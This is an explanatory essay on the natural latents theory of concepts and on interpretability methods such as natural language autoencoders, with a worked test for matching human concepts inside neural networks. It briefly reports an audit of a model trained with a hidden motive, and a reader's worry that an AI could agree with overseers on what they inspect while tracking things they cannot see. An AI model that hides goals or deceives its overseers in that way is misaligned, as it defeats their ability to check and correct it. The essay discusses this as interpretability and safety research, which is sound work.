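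The theory itself gives the objection some force. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents who want to communicate can find parts of the world that have natural latents and use words for those latents. If human languages developed this way, a language model's training data is full of labels for the variables they are looking for. But the labels come without the observables. A researcher can choose two patches of a dog's coat in a photograph as X1 and X2, but it is far less clear what the two parts of the world would be in a sentence about a dog.

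Another commenter thought the choice of data mattered little for the questions researchers can answer now, such as why networks divide their work into modules or how they correct errors in their own activations. The commenter expected the underlying laws to be much the same for any realistic data. Wentworth agreed that researchers mostly ask such questions but saw this as the problem, because none of them connects the inside of a network to the environment. The two were partly discussing different projects. Text may work as well as images for a general science of learning, but images are an easier place to start looking for natural latents of physical things. Results from image generators would still have to carry over to language models, the systems safety researchers most need to audit.

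### Translating activations directly into English

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a way of translating activations that relies on no theorem about concepts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the SAE's sparse code with ordinary text. One language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a few paragraphs about it. A second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards the pair for a small average error:

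‖h − AR(z)‖², where z is the text that the verbalizer wrote for activation h

This formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. To start the two models off in English, the researchers first trained them on Claude's summaries of the passages that had produced the activations. After the main training, the reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the variance.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the verbalizer's texts mentioned Russian long before the answer began. This helped the researchers find faulty training examples in which the question was in English but the answer was still in its original language. They also tested whether the texts were connected to the model's behaviour. In the couplet about the rabbit, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, along with related words, and used the reconstructor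 to turn the change into an adjustment to the activations. The model then changed its rhyme accordingly about half the time.

In a harder test, an AI auditor had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the auditor succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with this tool and less than 3 percent without it, even when the auditor had other interpretability tools. Neither figure includes runs where the auditor could search the model's training data.

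Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge three drawbacks. The texts often include false details, such as quotations that appear nowhere in the input, and are more reliable about general themes. The verbalizer might also add inferred information that the activation does not contain. Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens (words or word fragments), so applying the method to every word of a long transcript would require too much computation.

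Later work suggests that the false details are hard to remove because the training objective allows them. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, a 2026 study, supports this. The true text beat texts about other activations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat fluent versions of itself with a few false claims only 56 to 64 percent of the time, when chance would give 50 percent.

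An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, illustrates the same point more starkly. The researchers started training with descriptions they had asked Claude to make implausible. The trained system explained 68 percent of the variance, almost as much as the 70 percent explained by a system that started with sensible descriptions. But a language model rated fewer than 1 percent of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6 percent for the other system.

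In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) slowed the growth of unsupported details by training on the whole range of activations that fit a text instead of a single best guess. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims but found that long training can make the texts worse for some kinds of auditing.

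Wentworth's worry about verbal labels such as "honesty" applies here too. Translating an activation into text and recovering it from that text does not remove the worry, because the text could be a consistent code that human readers misunderstand. The hidden-motive results are evidence that researchers can learn something useful before they solve this problem.

None of these experiments tests natural latents. The researchers did not choose two parts of the world as observables, or check whether a feature or description mediated between them or could be recovered from each. SAE features and verbalizer texts could still be candidates for such a test.

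## Running the test, and where it falls short

Wentworth expects that researchers will usually find a candidate inside a network by whatever method they like, and only then check whether it meets the two conditions. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* implies a procedure with five steps:

1. Choose two observables, X1 and X2, about which the human and the network make nearly the same predictions.
2. Find a natural latent over them in the human's model. This is the human concept to match.
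3. Choose a candidate inside the network, which can be a set of activations or any function of them.
4. Test mediation by measuring how much X1 still reveals about X2 to someone who knows the candidate's value.
5. Test redundancy by measuring how uncertain the candidate's value remains to someone who sees only X1, and to someone who sees only X2.

By Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, a candidate that mediates contains the human concept, possibly along with other information. If the candidate is redundant, the human concept contains it. If it passes both tests, the two match. In the die example, activations that mediate between the first hundred rolls and the next hundred must encode the bias. Activations that are redundant but don't mediate might encode only how often a one or a two comes up, which is part of the bias.

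### An illustration with shared bits

Suppose X1 and X2 are strings of five random bits. Three of the bits are the same in both strings, and each string also has two private bits that are independent of everything else. The human concept is the three shared bits. Four candidates would give these results, with all errors in bits:

| Candidate | Dependence left unexplained | Uncertainty given X1 | Uncertainty given X2 | Conclusion |
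|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three shared bits | 0 | 0 | 0 | Matches the concept |
| The shared bits and X1's private bits | 0 | 0 | 2 | Contains the concept |
| One shared bit | 2 | 0 | 0 | Is part of the concept |
| One shared bit and X1's private bits | 2 | 0 | 2 | None |

The size of an error also puts an upper limit on how many extra or missing bits a candidate has. In this example, the errors equal those numbers exactly. The candidate with X1's private bits has two bits too many, and the single shared bit has two too few. The test doesn't depend on how the bits are encoded, so a network that stored the three shared bits as a number from 0 to 7 would also pass.

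Passing only one test can mean very little. An early layer that still holds a whole image passes the mediation test, and a dead unit that always outputs zero passes the redundancy test.

Redundancy is also easier to test than mediation. To show redundancy, a researcher can train one predictor to guess the candidate from X1 alone and another to guess it from X2 alone. If both succeed, X1 and X2 each contain the information. To show mediation, the researcher must show that, once the candidate is known, no method of examining X1 would improve the prediction of X2, and a weak predictor may miss the remaining dependence. A reader asked Wentworth whether he would check the conditions statistically, on samples of data, or by analysing how the network works. He called this a big open question. Sampling is easier, but it covers only the situations in the sample.

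### The image editor

Wentworth and Lorell have made one serious attempt to use natural latents inside a large network. In late 2023 and early 2024, they spent three to four months trying to build an image editor. They planned to take a standard image generator, find natural latents among its internal variables and let users change them. If natural latents match human concepts better than other internal variables do, users should feel that they are changing things they recognise in the picture.

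Lorell and Wentworth called the project a "speedrun" because they tried the easiest and crudest option at every step. They thought this probably wouldn't work, but that the failures would show them what to fix. It did not work very well, and they learned little from it. At the end of 2024, Wentworth wrote that he and Lorell considered the project "a pretty major mistake".

Wentworth had reported better results from an earlier trial with a small network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. He later said that the two projects had been about equally successful but had different goals. In the MNIST trial, it was enough to move anything in the image in some natural way, while for the editor, he and Lorell wanted to be able to move one person's head.

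The failure is only weak evidence against the theory. Wentworth published no measurements of mediation or redundancy from the project, so it is hard to tell whether the generator lacked suitable latents or whether he and Lorell failed to find them. An editor also works only if the network uses the variable to produce its output, which the theorem does not guarantee.

They also spent several weeks trying to apply natural latents to fluid mechanics, hoping to eventually build a much faster fluid simulator. By the end of 2024 this had produced nothing notable, and they had begun another project with an image generator. Wentworth's report a year later, *The Plan − 2025 Update*, mentions no result from either project. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that one to ten full-time researchers work in the area, and most of the output it lists is theory. As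 of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a run of the matching test on a trained network.

### Agreeing on the observables

The choice of observables determines which concept a researcher can find. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives the example of two gas-filled pistons that push against each other. Distant regions X1 and X2 share temperature, pressure and density if they are in the same piston, but only pressure if they are in different pistons, because the pistons can settle at different temperatures. The regions must also be far enough apart, because neighbouring molecules affect each other in ways that no summary of the whole gas captures.

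Adragna, a commenter, objected that any collection of data contains a huge number of natural latents. A set of dogs may have one, but so may every subset of it, such as the dogs with three legs and grey fur. The theorem does not settle which of these we should expect an advanced AI to learn, because it applies to whatever observables a researcher chooses and does not rank them.

Wentworth has argued elsewhere that the physical world gives agents strong reason to prefer some variables over others. Physical influences are local, so an agent naturally senses separate patches of space and time, and would have little reason to define a variable that mixes the states of five distant patches. This argument helps with gases and chairs, but it doesn't settle whether to consider all dogs or only the grey three-legged ones.

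A critic writing in February 2026 accepted the mathematics but doubted that similar concepts in different networks reflect the structure of the world. Networks learn from photographs that people chose to take, with cameras built for the wavelengths people can see, and from text about things people care about. A network that learned only from cosmological data, or from simulations of quantum systems, might form concepts with no human counterpart. The critic argued that the similarity comes from how companies currently train AI and could disappear if they trained it differently.

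One reader worried that an AI may learn from things humans can't learn much from. Wentworth and Lorell replied that agreement about the chosen observables is enough. The same reply applies to the test here, because the theorem holds whatever the reason for the agreement, including shared training data. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the next network will agree about the same observables, so a researcher would have to check again.

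One reader thought partial agreement might bring back familiar problems of deception. If an AI and its overseers agree about everything the overseers can inspect, the test can match the concepts that explain those things, but it can't show what else the AI tracks, such as the genocide that never reaches the news in Wentworth's example. Another reader noted that "seems good but is actually bad" may be as natural a concept as "good", so a researcher who found something like "good" in a network would still have to tell the two apart.

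### Dogs and atoms

With more than two observables, strict redundancy requires that each one alone be enough to work out the latent. The concept "dog" fails this test when the observables are an animal's atoms because, as one commenter pointed out, no single atom reveals whether it belongs to a dog, a cat or an elephant. A small cluster of atoms rarely does either, unless it includes DNA. The commenter also imagined a precisely engineered nanomachine in which no small piece would reveal what the whole was doing.

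Wentworth and Lorell have a weaker version of redundancy, which requires only that someone could still work out the latent while ignoring any one part. Wentworth told the commenter that this version is too weak, because he could ignore far more than one atom and still recognise the dog. He would like a condition in between, such as one requiring that most random samples of 2 percent of the atoms be enough to identify the animal.

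Wentworth doesn't yet know how to make this work. Some codes spread a message across many variables so that any 2 percent of them reveal all of it and any smaller set reveals nothing. Such a code meets the proposed condition without having the simple structure he wants. But each variable has to hold an enormous amount of information, so limiting the size of the variables might exclude these codes. He said that he and Lorell were actively working on the problem.

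Instead of atoms, a researcher could choose two large observables, such as the front and back halves of the animal. Either half is enough to identify a dog. But the halves also share a coat colour, size and age, so knowing only that the animal is a dog leaves much of the dependence between them unexplained. A natural latent over the two halves would have to include all of these, so "dog" would be only one part of it, like the single shared bit in the table.

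### Concepts made of several latents

Wentworth and Lorell think most everyday concepts, such as cars, trees, rolling and orangeness, are structures built from several natural latents, each with its own observables.

A wooden chair is a fairly simple case. Someone can measure its shape at any time, so the shape is a natural latent over different moments. At any one moment, someone who knows the shape can work out the chair's position and orientation from any of its parts, so the position and orientation form a natural latent over the parts. Treating the chair as a single rigid object makes sense only while both conditions hold.

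"Dog" also involves two latents. Whether a particular animal is a dog is roughly a natural latent over the animal's properties, because you can tell from its face, its bark or its genome alone. The general properties of dogs are a natural latent over large sets of randomly chosen dogs, perhaps 1,000 or 10,000 in each. The sets have to be large because any one dog might be atypical, such as a dog with only three legs.

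This looks circular, since the general properties of dogs depend on which animals count as dogs, and vice versa. Wentworth and Lorell answer that standard clustering algorithms are circular in the same way. Such an algorithm starts from a guess about which points belong together, calculates the typical properties of each group, uses those properties to reassign the points, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Several groupings may be stable, but usually only a few are. A reader objected that someone still has to decide which properties to compare, and may need to know what a dog is to do so. Wentworth agreed that this was a separate problem, but he expects the choice to matter little for real categories, because clustering animals by genome or by appearance gives mostly the same groups.

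The dog example also shows that a human concept can refer to far more than anyone has in mind. The typical dog genome is one of the general properties of dogs, and it takes up about 1.2 gigabytes. People organise their thinking around a variable whose value they mostly don't know, and Wentworth and Lorell say it is still an open research question why this is useful. This gap in people's knowledge complicates the matching test. A network that represents only what dogs look and sound like would contain only part of the latent, but that part might be nearly everything a person means by the word.

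In 2024, Lorell and Wentworth were working on a simple clustering model with two sets of latents, each natural over different variables once the other set is known. By the end of 2025, they could use natural latents to justify some clusterings and, to some extent, some ways of dividing a system into components, such as an electronic circuit into wires and transistors. The five-step test handles one latent at a time, so to match "dog", a researcher would need a version that covers the whole structure.

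### Kinds, and concepts that depend on minds

The chair and dog examples partly answer the critic who complained that natural latents lump particular trees together with the category "tree". A particular object has latents over its own parts and moments, while a category has latents over its members. The theory can express this difference only after a person has chosen the observables, and most of the difference lies in that choice.

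Another critic of the 2025 report doubted that there is a single theory of concepts. On this view, asking for the formula for good concepts is like asking for the formula for a strong economy, because many mechanisms in a mind help its concepts work and natural latents would describe at most a few of them.

Wentworth and Lorell's examples are mostly gases, coins, magnets, animals and simple objects. They rarely discuss concepts like friendship or goodness, though these are closer to what an AI would need to understand to act on human values. They do discuss laws, which exist only because people agree on them. Most people, police officers and courts in a country have similar ideas of what its laws are, so an observer could learn the laws by watching any large group of them. Even an alien would have reason to track the laws. It would have to change many people's behavior to change them, not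 just think about the same people differently.

The same approach might work for humour. Two large groups of people could serve as the observables, and what they find funny would be part of what they have in common. A network that predicts both groups well could then have a variable that matches what they share. But the reader who objected that love and humour depend on the human mind also argued that how people would revise their values as they learn and reflect may depend on how human minds work. An AI could match a person's present concept and still extend it differently to new cases.

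### What the theory still lacks

Wentworth and Lorell still published some work on natural latents in 2025, but their main focus shifted. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth calls natural latents a major foothold and says he and Lorell are looking for the next one.

The theory doesn't explain how best to represent the information in a natural latent. In a gas, for example, any two of temperature, pressure and density determine the third, so each pair is the same natural latent in a different form, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one pair to another. Wentworth would also like to know why so many technical diagrams, from circuits to dependency graphs, consist of components joined by lines. One commenter suggested that this is because human minds can't follow very many interacting causes at once. Nobody draws a diagram of why methanol freezes at −98°C instead of −96°C, because it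 would need too many arrows for anyone to understand.

The theory can help identify which variables belong in a law, such as temperature and pressure for gases, but it doesn't supply the equation that relates them. It also doesn't explain how to generate realistic low-level detail from a high-level description. An image editor has a similar task when it moves someone's head and has to invent the background that the head was hiding. To fill in one small region, a program first needs realistic surroundings for it, and Wentworth and Lorell don't know how to produce those either.

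Wentworth's exploratory essay *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?* approaches the same subject differently. Suppose a function with randomly chosen outputs turns a million input bits into one output bit. Someone who knows the function and all but 50 of the input bits has less than a trillionth of a bit of information about the output. Almost all functions are this sensitive, and real observers never know every input. Wentworth therefore suggests that natural concepts come from the rare functions, such as the energy of a gas, that still give useful answers when some inputs are missing.

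He does not define "insensitive" precisely, and the comments show why this is difficult. One reader proposed that such functions come from symmetries, as conserved quantities do in physics. Another replied with an example of a conserved quantity that is as sensitive as possible. In a string of random bits where an even number of bits flip at a time, whether the number of ones is odd or even never changes, but someone who knows all the bits except one still has no idea which it is.

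Harwood's *Condensation* (2026) begins a detailed explanation of Sam Eisenstat's theory of the same name. Like the theory of natural latents, Eisenstat's theory uses latent variables to describe structure that several observables share. It starts from compression, the problem of describing data in as few bits as possible. Others have written about how the two theories are connected.

The largest gap is in explaining how a network comes to represent structure in the world. Wentworth would like to find general laws of this process that don't require knowing the structure in advance. Researchers could then train different networks on images or video of physical systems, see which internal structures recur, and use the laws to work out what natural concepts are. This would reverse the matching test, which starts with a human concept and looks for it in the network.

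He thinks that singular learning theory, which relates what a network learns to the geometry of its possible settings, is probably a necessary foundation. A commenter objected that the standard version describes an ideal learner that considers every possible setting of the network, while real training makes small changes to the current one. If a solution has 1,000 parts and is useless until all are in place, training will almost never find it. But the time required depends mainly on the largest piece if the network can learn the solution in useful pieces of at most 50 parts. A network could therefore fail to learn a natural latent that would improve its predictions if no part of that latent helps on its own.
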